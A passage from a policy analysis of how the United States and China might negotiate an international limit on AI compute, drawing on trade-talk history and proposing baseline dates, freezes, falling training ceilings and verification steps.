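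Plutonium made during a delay will still be usable in a weapon decades later, but chips lose value much faster. At the recent growth rate, the chips sold in a year provide about 39 times as much total computing power as those sold four years earlier, so a state that used the talks to build up its stock would soon see its advantage shrink if the race continued. It would keep most of the benefit only if a freeze then stopped everyone from buying better chips. Unlike Pakistan, which could block a treaty indefinitely, a state stalling for a better share of compute would eventually have to sign.

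## The record in trade negotiations

Governments sign trade agreements far more often than arms treaties, so economists can compare how long the talks take. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found an average of 28 months between the announcement of talks and the announcement of a deal.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that talks still under way will soon end in a deal. They estimate that doubling the number of countries at the table lowers that chance by about 36 per cent. Talks that span different regions are about half as likely to conclude at any given moment as talks within one region. Countries that are richer or trade more finish sooner, but how much the partners already export to each other makes no measurable difference. On these estimates,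 talks between the United States and China would go faster because they involve only two parties, but slower because the countries are in different regions.

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990. The median length was about 21 months, but India and Sri Lanka needed only 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years. Democracies finished faster, which Lechner and Wüthrich attribute to the elections their leaders face. For a treaty that requires new commitments on 10 per cent of the items in the partners' earlier agreements, they predict 789 days for a fairly democratic group and 985 for a less democratic one. The difference disappears when about 19 per cent of the items require new commitments. A compute limit would consist almost entirely of new commitments, so an approaching election might not speed up the negotiations.

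Escape clauses, which let a country suspend its obligations in an emergency, are also associated with shorter talks. Talks are about 11 per cent shorter for each step up a five-point scale of such clauses, and about 19 per cent longer for each step up a scale of conditions on their use. This fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain longer over terms they expect to last. Some of the other estimates are less stable. In 2016 Lechner and Wüthrich found that talks did not last longer when opening positions were far apart, but their revised analysis reversed that finding.

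These samples include only signed agreements. In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) traced every attempt by the United States and Canada since 1980 to negotiate a trade agreement and found that 46 per cent had failed, after at least 161 years of talks in total. A government in its fourth year of negotiation can't infer from the signed agreements that its talks are only running late, because they may never finish.

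None of this shows who was stalling. Canada's talks with Thailand ended because of a military coup, and Konken finds that many others lapsed when a new leader took office with different priorities. Talks that one party is stalling can last as long as talks that are simply difficult. An analyst still has to examine individual cases to find out what each party gained while it waited.

### The Uruguay Round and the American clock

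The Uruguay Round of world trade talks began in September 1986, and its members planned to finish in four years. They missed that deadline when ministers failed to agree on farm subsidies in December 1990. The US Congress set the deadline that eventually mattered.

Congress can normally amend the laws that put a trade agreement into effect. This makes other governments reluctant to make their best offer, because Congress might accept their concession and remove what they received in return. Under *fast-track authority*, Congress promised to vote yes or no on the whole package, but only until a set date. After that date the American president could keep negotiating, but nobody could be sure that what he signed would survive Congress. The date therefore became a deadline for every government in the talks, and every delegation knew it because it was in a public statute.

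The negotiators knew the deadline but did not believe it would hold. Congress had already extended fast-track authority once, in 1991, and the next deadline was 1 March 1993. *Negotiations to Await New U.S. Fast Track Authority?* (Raghavan, 1993) reported that most of the key countries had privately not taken that date seriously since October. They were right, as Congress allowed another six months in June.

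The new deadline was 15 December 1993, and this time the delegations worked to meet it. The Wilson Quarterly (2015) describes weeks of daily meetings and round-the-clock sessions in early December. The United States and the European Community compromised on anti-dumping rules. On audiovisual, financial and shipping services, they "agreed to disagree" for the time being, according to the encyclopedia entry *Uruguay Round*. Peter Sutherland, who ran the talks, closed them on the evening of the 15th. Raghavan (1993) noted in *Negotiations End, But Many Loose Ends Still* that many issues remained unsettled, and governments finished some of the market-access talks weeks later.

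The deadline was less rigid than it looked. Five days before it, Raghavan (1993) wrote in *US Fast Track Deadline* that Congress and the president could probably agree on a convenient reading of it. Other conditions had also changed since the talks failed in December 1990. The United States and the European Community had settled most of their dispute over farming in November 1992, and the four largest trading powers had agreed on a package of tariff cuts in July 1993. The deadline probably determined the day of the deal and which disputes the parties left out, but it is less clear that the deal would have failed without it.

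Some of the delay was useful. The agreement went further on services and intellectual property than it could have in 1990, and it created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which was not in the original plan.

### Doha

The next round began at Doha in November 2001 with a deadline of 1 January 2005, which ministers missed. They came close to agreeing on an outline in July 2008, but the talks broke down over how far poor countries could raise tariffs to protect farmers from a surge of imports. In December 2015 the members recorded that they disagreed on whether the Doha mandate still applied.

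The Doha Round also faced a US deadline, the expiry of the president's fast-track authority in the middle of 2007. Congress did not renew the authority until 2015. A fast-track deadline had focused negotiators in 1993, but this one had little effect, mainly because the parties were still far apart and could accept failure, since the Uruguay Round rules would stay in force either way. Konken similarly argues that each further failure to reach a regional deal does less harm, because tariffs are already low and many agreements are in place.

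VoxEU's *Reviving WTO* offers explanations for slow trade talks that don't involve stalling, such as the complexity of services and the loss of political will after the Cold War. The number of participants also grew, from 23 in the first world trade round, which took six months in 1947, to 153 in the Doha round by Moser and Rose's count.

But delay changed the bargain in the Doha talks. China joined the WTO a month after the talks began, and its goods exports grew more than fivefold between 2001 and 2008. The United States then wanted larger concessions from China, India and Brazil than it had expected to need in 2001, while those countries held to the original mandate, which had promised favourable treatment for developing economies. China benefited from the delay without having to cause it. Negotiators on a compute limit could face the same problem if they agreed on principles early and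 then spent several years on the numbers.

### Brexit

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives a departing member two years to negotiate its exit. Its membership then ends, with or without an agreement, unless it and all the other members agree to more time. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017, which started the two-year period.

Both sides would have lost trade if the talks had failed, but Britain had more to lose, since the EU bought about 45 per cent of its exports. British ministers had wanted to discuss future trade alongside the terms of exit, but in June 2017 they agreed to discuss money, citizens' rights and the Irish border first, as the EU wanted. The European Court of Justice confirmed in December 2018 that Britain could avoid the deadline by cancelling its departure without the EU's consent, but the British government had ruled this out.

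Britain and the EU reached an exit agreement in November 2018, four months before the deadline. The British Parliament then rejected it three times. EU leaders moved the deadline from 29 March 2019 to 12 April, then to 31 October and finally to 31 January 2020. By then the main obstacle was disagreement within Parliament, but the deadline put pressure on the talks between Britain and the EU.

People still dispute whether the deadline produced concessions. Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and promised to leave the EU on 31 October with or without an agreement. EU leaders had insisted they would not reopen the text, but on 17 October agreed to a new version. It dropped the "backstop" that might have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union with the EU. Johnson's supporters credit the change to his threat to leave without an agreement.

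The timing and terms of the new deal give reasons to doubt this. In September Parliament had passed a law requiring Johnson to ask for an extension if it had not approved a deal by 19 October. The law greatly weakened his threat to leave without a deal, and the EU changed its position after that. The new text also put customs checks between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The EU had proposed a similar arrangement in February 2018, and Johnson's predecessor had said that no British prime minister could accept it. The EU agreed to reopen the text, which it had previously refused to do, and in return Britain moved towards the EU's first proposal.

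Britain faced a second deadline after leaving the EU, because it kept most of its old trading terms only until 31 December 2020. The parties could have extended this transition, but only by a decision before 1 July, and the British Parliament had forbidden ministers to agree. Johnson announced an earlier deadline of 15 October for a trade deal and let it pass. The two sides then set 13 December as the day to decide whether to continue, and on that day they agreed to keep negotiating. They reached a deal on 24 December, a week before the transition ended. It kept trade free of tariffs and quotas, and gave Britain a quarter of the value of the EU's catch in British waters, much less than it had asked for.

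### The American and Chinese truce

The United States and China, which would have to negotiate a compute limit, have already negotiated over tariffs. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, each side raised its tariffs until the American rate on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent in April and the Chinese rate on American goods reached 125 per cent. China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. In Geneva on 12 May, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days.

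| Deadline | What would lapse or begin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | End of the Geneva pause | Trump extended it by 90 days on 11 August |
| 1 November 2025 | A further American tariff of 100 per cent | Trump dropped it after meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October |
| 10 November 2025 | End of the extended pause | A one-year truce agreed in Busan replaced it |
| 10 November 2026 | End of the Busan truce | On 23 September the US announced two more months |
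| 27 November 2026 | End of China's pause in its ban on selling certain minerals to the US | On 24 November China extended the pause to 27 January |
| 10 January 2027 | End of the truce | Not yet reached |

The threat of 1 November followed China's decision on 9 October to extend its licensing to more rare earths and to some goods made abroad with Chinese material. In Busan, China suspended the October rules and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, and Washington lowered its tariffs. China kept the licensing system it had created in April, so it could still slow shipments without breaking the truce.

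The September 2026 extension of the US-China trade truce settled very little. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", but did not promise one by January, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, which relays a Bloomberg report, puts the shortfall at $17 billion. It adds that Washington first considered an extension of three to six months and that Beijing wanted a longer one.

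Einar Tangen, an analyst in Beijing, called the extension of the US-China trade truce "a temporary sandbag" and thought it would look good for Trump before the November elections (Outlook India, *US-China Trade Truce Extended*). China's commerce ministry said the extension created a stable environment for further talks (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). Beijing put its part into effect on 9 November, one day before the old terms expired (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026).

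The truce paused tariffs and some export bans, but both countries kept trying to depend less on each other. The US Defense Department bought a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price. China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but its total exports grew because it sold more to other countries, and its trade surplus reached a record of almost $1.2 trillion.

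American dependence will take longer to reduce than either extension allows. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a market commentary, reports that China does 91 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining and makes 94 per cent of its magnets. It describes as optimistic Trump's claim that the United States will catch up within ten months. If he were right and the gap closed steadily, China would lose a fifth of its leverage during a two-month truce. If catching up takes until the end of 2030, it would lose about 4 per cent. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to the Chinese foreign ministry, told Bloomberg that China could live with two months because the United States would not become independent of Chinese supplies in that time, which suggests he expects a loss closer to 4 per cent.

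### Were chip controls part of the bargain?

In late May 2025, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China after accusing it of withholding rare-earth export licences. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two sides agreed in London that the licences would resume. Because the United States introduced the restriction during the dispute and lifted it within weeks, it may have intended to trade it away from the start.

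The H20, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier American rules, is a harder case. The government had blocked its sale since April 2025. Bessent told a Senate committee in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. In July the government said it would license sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this had been part of the agreement on magnets. Nvidia had also been lobbying for the change, arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, so the talks may not have been the only reason.

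The exchange at Busan was more explicit. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, and China suspended its October controls on rare earths. Both sides suspended recent measures but kept the restrictions they had before the dispute.

The events of November 2026 suggest the opposite. Washington announced its rule on chips in overseas data centres two months into an extended truce and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Eight days after the rule was announced,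 the ministry still extended the pause on its ban on mineral exports to the United States, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports.

Beijing may have extended the pause to gain time to negotiate a softer version of the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls and had to "negotiate night and day" with Trump's friendlier officials before the next summit in December. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* says that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had already suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. On this reading, China extended the pause because it was under pressure itself. But the extension lasts only two months, so the threat of a ban remains. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund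 noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements for the minerals remain in force. The day after China's announcement, Washington presented plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

The United States and China have traded concessions on chip controls, but mostly on recent controls that were easy to restore. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

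### Do larger reserves bring better terms?

Brexit supports the claim fairly well. A failure of the talks would have hurt the EU less than Britain, and the EU largely got its way on the order of the talks, the financial settlement and the Irish border. But Britain got a trade deal without tariffs or quotas while leaving the single market, which some European politicians had said it should not expect. The Uruguay Round is difficult to judge. The United States had the largest market and the least time, and it gained new rules on services and patents but failed to open Europe's market for films.

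In the trade dispute between the United States and China, economic size was a poor guide to how long each side could hold out. The United States found the standoff hard to sustain, even though its economy was larger and much less dependent on exports, and its 145 per cent tariffs shut out most Chinese goods. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it couldn't get enough magnets. Bloomberg reporters write in The Straits Times that Beijing's mineral controls helped pressure Washington to back down.

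A large economy can therefore be short of time if it is about to run out of one cheap but essential part. In compute talks, that part might be high-bandwidth memory for China and perhaps rare earths again for the United States. The claim about reserves still holds if "reserves" means the supply of whatever runs out first. But an analyst who identifies the scarce item only after seeing who gave way can make the claim fit any outcome. To test the claim, the analyst would have to name the item before the talks and estimate how many weeks it would last.

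The evidence from rare earths also has limits. Washington had other reasons to lower its tariffs, since financial markets fell sharply in April 2025 and American retailers were warning of empty shelves. China had reasons too, including the loss of American orders at its factories.

### Do extensions weaken later deadlines?

Delegations in Geneva ignored the fast-track deadline of March 1993 after an earlier extension, and once the first Doha deadlines had passed, nobody seems to have conceded much to meet a later one. The truce between the United States and China looks similar. Trump signed the first extension one day before the truce expired, the governments agreed the Busan truce 11 days before expiry, and they announced the third extension 48 days before. Negotiators who felt pressure from a November deadline would probably not have postponed it in September, although Xi's state visit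 was a convenient occasion to announce the extension.

The two clearest successes contradict the claim. The December 1993 deadline worked after Congress had extended fast-track authority twice, and the December 2020 deadline worked after Britain's departure had been postponed three times. The British deadline worked because the final date for requesting more time had passed in July, and an extension would have required both a change in British law and a new agreement with the EU. Johnson's own deadlines, which he could move by making a speech, had no such effect in the same talks. In 1993 Congress could have granted a third extension, but every delegation would have had to guess whether it would.

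The procedure for getting the next extension is therefore stronger evidence than a history of past ones. Washington and Beijing have had three extensions, so the rule of succession used earlier would give an 80 per cent chance of another in January. The procedure suggests a higher figure, since each leader can extend most of his side's measures with a signature. The new chip rule and the threatened tariff are reasons for a lower one. In any case, neither side has to make its best offer by 10 January.

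### When the stake is security

Trade negotiators can usually repair an unequal bargain with money. If China falls $17 billion behind on farm purchases, it can buy more next year or accept a higher tariff. Washington could not so easily compensate Beijing for a military disadvantage, or accept farm purchases in return for its lead in AI. Tariffs are also easier to reverse than chip sales, because a government can lift a tariff as quickly as it imposed it but can't get advanced chips back after selling them.

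In the truce, each government bargained over some of its export controls but held back those it thought most important for security. China has suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Washington allowed sales of older chips but not the newest ones. A compute limit would fall almost wholly among the controls that governments keep out of the bargain.

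Delay also does different damage in trade talks than in compute talks. When trade talks drag on, both countries usually lose some of the extra trade that an agreement would have brought. VoxEU's *The suspense of trade agreements* finds that longer negotiations also reduce the growth in trade that normally begins before a deal takes effect. Neither loss gives one country lasting power over the other, but a delay in compute talks could give that power to the state that builds faster.

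An extension that does little harm in trade talks could do considerable harm in talks on compute, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by about a sixth during a two-month extension. If the two governments extended compute talks as casually as they have extended their tariff truce, they would be negotiating over a noticeably different stock of chips each time they met.

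## Arranging talks so that delay pays less

If a negotiator can arrange the talks so that the other side gains little by waiting, she has less need to know whether it is stalling. Several methods might do this. No government has tried any of them in talks on compute, so any account of their effects is a prediction based on bargaining theory and talks on other subjects.

### An early baseline date

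A treaty that freezes compute needs a *baseline date*, the date whose holdings determine each side's limit. In the example with 75 and 15 units, the leader's compute doubles each year and the follower's triples. If the baseline is the day of signature, a year of talks raises the ratio of the follower's limit to the leader's from 0.20 to 0.30. If the negotiators instead fix the baseline on the day the talks open, the limits are 75 and 15 whenever they sign, and waiting no longer improves the follower's terms.

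The follower still gains something by waiting, because an early baseline doesn't stop it from building. If the talks failed after a year, it would enter the race that followed with 45 units against 150. An interim freeze would remove that gain too.

| Rule during the talks | Follower's ratio if they sign after a year | Follower's ratio if the talks fail after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline on the day of signature | 0.30 | 0.30 |
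| Baseline on the day the talks open | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Interim freeze from the day the talks open | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An early baseline favours the side that is growing more slowly, and it requires larger cuts as time passes, because both sides have to give up the chips they added after the baseline date. After one year, the leader would lose 75 of its 150 units and the follower 30 of its 45. After two years, the leader would lose 225 of 300 and the follower 120 of 135. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which, as Scher and colleagues point out, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But companies that had paid for the chips would lobby against giving them up, and the governments might move the date instead.

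The baseline no longer discourages delay if the follower thinks the negotiators are likely enough to move it to the day of signature. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a chance of just over one in four is enough to make a year's wait worthwhile.

The date also has to be in the past when the negotiators announce it. With three months' warning, the two states would reach about 89 and 20 units even at their normal growth rates, and they would probably build faster. A past date still wouldn't prevent the stockpiling that Barnett expects before a ban, because chips that inspectors never find can't count against anyone's limit.

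Inspectors could work out past holdings from manufacturers' sales records, which Scher and colleagues propose using to trace existing chips. The records would miss smuggled chips and wouldn't show who was renting compute. The two sides could also disagree about which date to use. The Chinese-owned share of the world's AI compute was falling at the end of 2025, so China would probably want an earlier date than the United States.

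### An interim freeze with simple checks

An interim freeze would have to cover deliveries of new chips as well as large training runs, or it could fail as Iran's first freeze did. It would also have to count chips in warehouses, because a follower that bought 30 units and left them in boxes could install them soon after the talks failed.

The checks can be fairly simple because new chips are easier to follow than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. For a freeze, the two sides could post inspectors at the few factories that make AI chips, including China's own, and use satellites to look for new data centres.

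Satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that matters little for a freeze. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so adding 10 per cent would take about 20 hidden sites of that size. Missing a site matters much more for a strict ceiling on training runs, because by Scher and colleagues' figures, a single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days. Governments might therefore be able to check compliance with a freeze well before they could do so for the treaty they were negotiating.

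China could object that a freeze locks in the American lead. That objection is sound if China's compute is growing faster than America's, but current chip production suggests the opposite. In that case, a freeze would stop China from falling further behind. With the growth rates in the example swapped, the follower's ratio would stay at 0.20 after a year under a freeze instead of falling to 0.13. China might still refuse because it expects its own factories to improve or fears that the freeze will become permanent.

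That fear has some basis, since a freeze can change which side stalls. Once both have stopped building, a leader with five times as much compute has little reason to hurry. The two governments could therefore have the freeze expire after six months unless both renewed it. The follower could refuse to renew until the leader made a serious offer, although a follower that only wanted to build could use the same refusal to end the freeze. A short term would also limit the economic harm. During a freeze, chipmakers would lose most of their sales in both countries, and AI companies would have no new chips to serve more customers.

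### Compensation for the side that is growing faster

The faster-growing side has good reason to resist both an early baseline and a freeze. Either would take away the better treaty terms it would get by waiting, and a freeze would also take away the stronger position it would have if the talks failed. It would probably accept either one only if the other side compensated it for part of the loss.

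The example gives a rough estimate of the allowance that would offset the follower's gain from waiting. If the follower values a treaty in proportion to its ratio and has a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a ratio of 0.30 in a year's time is worth about 0.27 today. A treaty that allowed the follower 20 units instead of 15 would therefore match what it could get by waiting a year. Matching a two-year wait would take about 26.5 units. A much smaller allowance would be enough if the follower feared losing the treaty altogether. With a 2 per cent chance of that each month, about 16 units would match either wait.

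A leader that also cares about the ratio should accept the first of these terms, because its advantage would be 3.75 to 1 with a treaty today and 3.33 to 1 after a year's delay. If it cares about its margin instead, there may be no terms that suit both sides, because it would lead by 55 units with a treaty today and by 105 after another year of building.

The leader could also offer access to chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using access to AI infrastructure, for permitted purposes, to encourage states to join their agreement. For China, this might mean renting American chips in monitored data centres. Washington could cut off a rental if Beijing broke the agreement, but it couldn't recover chips it had sold. Beijing would value a rental less than a purchase because it could be cut off. Washington could offer to ease its November 2026 rule on rented chips, and the two governments have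 traded recent controls of this kind before.

The follower could also be offered money. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, countries cap their total production of compute and sell companies tradable permits to build it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that this makes payment relatively hard to evade, because companies have to buy the permits before they build. Plan A would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Two governments could instead give the follower part of it, or let the follower sell permits to the leader. A follower that sold its five extra units would be back at 15, so selling would suit a government that wanted income more than computing power.

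The other side can learn from any payment for signing to hold out for the next one. The leader can reduce that risk by announcing the payment when the talks open and refusing to raise it later. It can also pay in instalments as inspections succeed, so that it doesn't pay in full for a promise that the other side later breaks.

### Limits that tighten as algorithms improve

A ceiling on training runs needs separate protection, because better algorithms weaken it during the talks even if neither side adds a chip. Negotiators could agree on a ceiling that starts to fall on the day the talks open, so that a government that wants a weak limit can't get one just by waiting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, and warns that automated AI research could speed it up. At that rate, the ceiling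 would have to halve about every seven and a half months to keep its effect. At sixtyfold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, it would have to halve every two months.

The two sides would still have to decide how fast the ceiling should fall. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of a technical body can change the ceiling immediately if inaction would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that countries would continuously renegotiate a related limit, on the size of chip clusters without built-in security features, because nothing would stop a state that makes its own chips from leaving those features out. Every renegotiation would be another chance to stall. A treaty could reduce this problem by cutting the ceiling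 threefold each year automatically unless both governments agreed to stop the cuts.

Pollution control offers a model for a limit that falls by default. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly cap on the compute that companies use to run AI models. It contrasts cap-and-trade schemes, in which the permitted total falls every year, with credit programmes, in which total emissions can keep growing because each company can exceed its baseline by buying credits.

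Even a falling ceiling on training compute would leave some gains in capability unrestricted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get more capability without a larger training run. Developers can let a model compute for longer before it answers, train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. Scher and colleagues' draft partly addresses this problem by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. It would also have the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing.

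A falling ceiling favours the government that most wants an effective limit. It may also favour the state with better algorithms, which gets more capability from the same FLOP. The ceiling's main drawback is that it becomes harder to enforce as it falls.

### Offers that get worse

A published schedule of worsening offers penalizes delay. The leader might allow the follower 20 units if it signs within three months, 19 within six and 18 within nine. Whether the follower believes the leader will keep to the schedule depends on which side's compute is growing faster. If the follower's compute triples each year and the leader's doubles, they will have about 34 and 126 units after nine months, a follower-to-leader ratio of 0.27. The leader would then be insisting on a ratio of 0.24 when the actual ratio was already higher and still rising, so the follower could reasonably expect the leader to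 give way.

A schedule of worsening offers is more believable when it comes from the side that is gaining. If the growth rates are swapped, the follower's ratio falls to 0.16 in six months and 0.13 in a year, so the leader would only be announcing what would probably happen anyway. But a follower that is losing ground already has a reason to hurry, so this is also where the schedule is least needed.

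The leader can partly get around this by offering something that will run out, such as money a legislature has approved for only one year. A fixed number of today's chips also loses value as newer ones appear. Either way, the schedule would penalize honest delay as well as stalling unless the parties agreed to pause it while inspectors finished a named test. If the leader quietly repeated its first offer after the date had passed, the follower would have little reason to believe the next schedule.

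### A deadline with an automatic consequence

A deadline is harder to ignore if its consequence follows without another decision. Two governments could agree that after a certain date each would switch off 5 per cent of its declared chips every month until they signed a treaty or both agreed to stop the shutdowns. Each government's inspectors could confirm the other's shutdowns, as in the last-resort shutdown that Barnett describes. In the example, the leader would switch off 3.75 units in the first month and the follower 0.75, so the follower-to-leader ratio would stay at 0.20. A stalling government couldn't get more time without the other's consent.

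Switching off the same percentage of chips on each side could still hurt the United States more, because American AI companies earn far more than Chinese ones and would probably lose much more money. The US government would prefer a consequence that hurt China more, such as the lapse of export licences. The best time to agree on a consequence is early in the talks, before either side knows which of them will need more time.

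A hard deadline may also produce a bad deal, because hurried negotiators might sign a limit that inspectors can't check. A state that obeyed it could then fall behind one that cheated. One safeguard is to allow enough time for the necessary work. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days just to register their chip clusters, so a three-month deadline would probably arrive before the two sides could compare full lists. Another safeguard is to sign only what inspectors can check and postpone the rest, as trade negotiators postponed their hardest disputes in 1993. If inspectors can't check even the main limit, it may be better to let the deadline pass.

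An ultimatum is riskier, because the party that makes it threatens to end the talks. As with an accusation of stalling, if a collapse would hurt that party four times as much as an earlier settlement would help it, it should make the threat only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other side will accept. Switching off chips is easier to reverse than a walkout, so a government can let it happen without losing the deal. That also makes the deadline more believable, since neither side has to pretend it is willing to lose the whole deal.

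### Partial agreements that build inspection first

All these ways of hurrying the talks could cut short work that would improve the treaty, such as the search for cheaper monitoring, which prolongs a pause in Gan's model. An interim freeze would reduce the harm of taking time for that work. If two governments can't agree on a freeze, they have to weigh what they might learn from testing inspection methods against the compute each will install in the meantime.

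Partial agreements could let governments start testing verification methods before they settle any limit. Scher and colleagues describe one such path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and research into verification. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of their data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the limits only after that, while testing ways to check how chips are used.

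The dialogue that Bessent outlined in November 2026 resembles the early part of this path. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported, but inspectors would not learn how to count chips from anything he listed.

A register of the largest data centres would be a more useful next step. Scher and colleagues' timetable for a full treaty covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Covering the smallest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take about two years. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be in relatively few large facilities, so the first step alone could cover much of the world's AI compute, and it could be checked by satellite. Joint safety research might also help. In Gan's example, a pause could last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both sides verifiably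 did the same amount of it.

If building continues under a partial agreement, the agreement favours whichever side gains from delay. An early baseline or a freeze would guard against this. A partial agreement can also relieve public pressure for a real limit, so governments may stop there. To prevent that, the agreement could name the tests that inspectors have to pass and the date when talks on limits will begin.

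### How exit terms affect haste

Fearon's argument that states bargain longer over lasting terms suggests that a shorter treaty could be quicker to sign. Finke proposes a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what must be achieved before its restrictions end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

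Limiting the first division of compute to a fixed period makes a better share less valuable. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and the same benefit every year, the first five years account for about 45 per cent of the value of a permanent treaty. Both sides therefore gain less than half as much by holding out for better terms in a five-year treaty as they would in a permanent one. The effect is weaker if they expect the first division to become the starting point for the next.

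The fixed period also moves some of the stalling to the end. Since Finke's agreement would lapse unless the parties reached a further agreement, a government that wanted to resume building could keep rejecting the proposed conditions. Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal could use the final months to prepare for a rapid restart. If the limits instead continued until both governments agreed to relax them, stalling would help whichever government wanted to keep them, and the other would be slower to sign.

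Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a country outside the treaty gained enough chips to catch up and began to build, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

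Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and a departing state would have to remove or disable all its larger chip clusters. A government afraid of being trapped would sign Finke's version more readily. But its rival might hesitate, because a state growing stronger could leave after a few months with its chips intact. Both might find it easier to accept a fixed first period with a strict exit clause than a permanent treaty that is easy to leave.

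### A checklist for the negotiator

The first steps reduce the gain from delay. The parties set the deadline last, when they have a better idea of how much honest work remains.

| Step | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate what each side would gain from a delay of one month, six months and two years. | A side that should be in a hurry keeps asking for more time. |
| 2. Fix a baseline date that has already passed. | Someone proposes to update it, or companies keep ordering chips as if someone will. |
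| 3. Offer a short freeze on new chips, with inspectors at the factories and satellite checks. | Chips pile up in warehouses, or the side with more compute loses interest in the talks. |
| 4. Offer compensation to the side that gives up more growth, with a date when the offer expires. | The date passes and the offer stays open. |
| 5. Register the largest data centres and test inspection methods, after agreeing what would count as success. | The tests succeed and nobody's position changes. |
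| 6. Put a falling ceiling on training runs in the draft. | Six months later, the draft still contains the original number. |
| 7. Settle the length of the first period and the notice for withdrawal. | One side rejects every default except the one that lets it resume building. |
| 8. Write down which terms would be worse than no deal. | The delegation starts to defend a limit that inspectors can't check. |
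| 9. Set a deadline that leaves time for the remaining tests, with a modest automatic consequence. | Officials spend the last weeks discussing an extension instead of the terms. |
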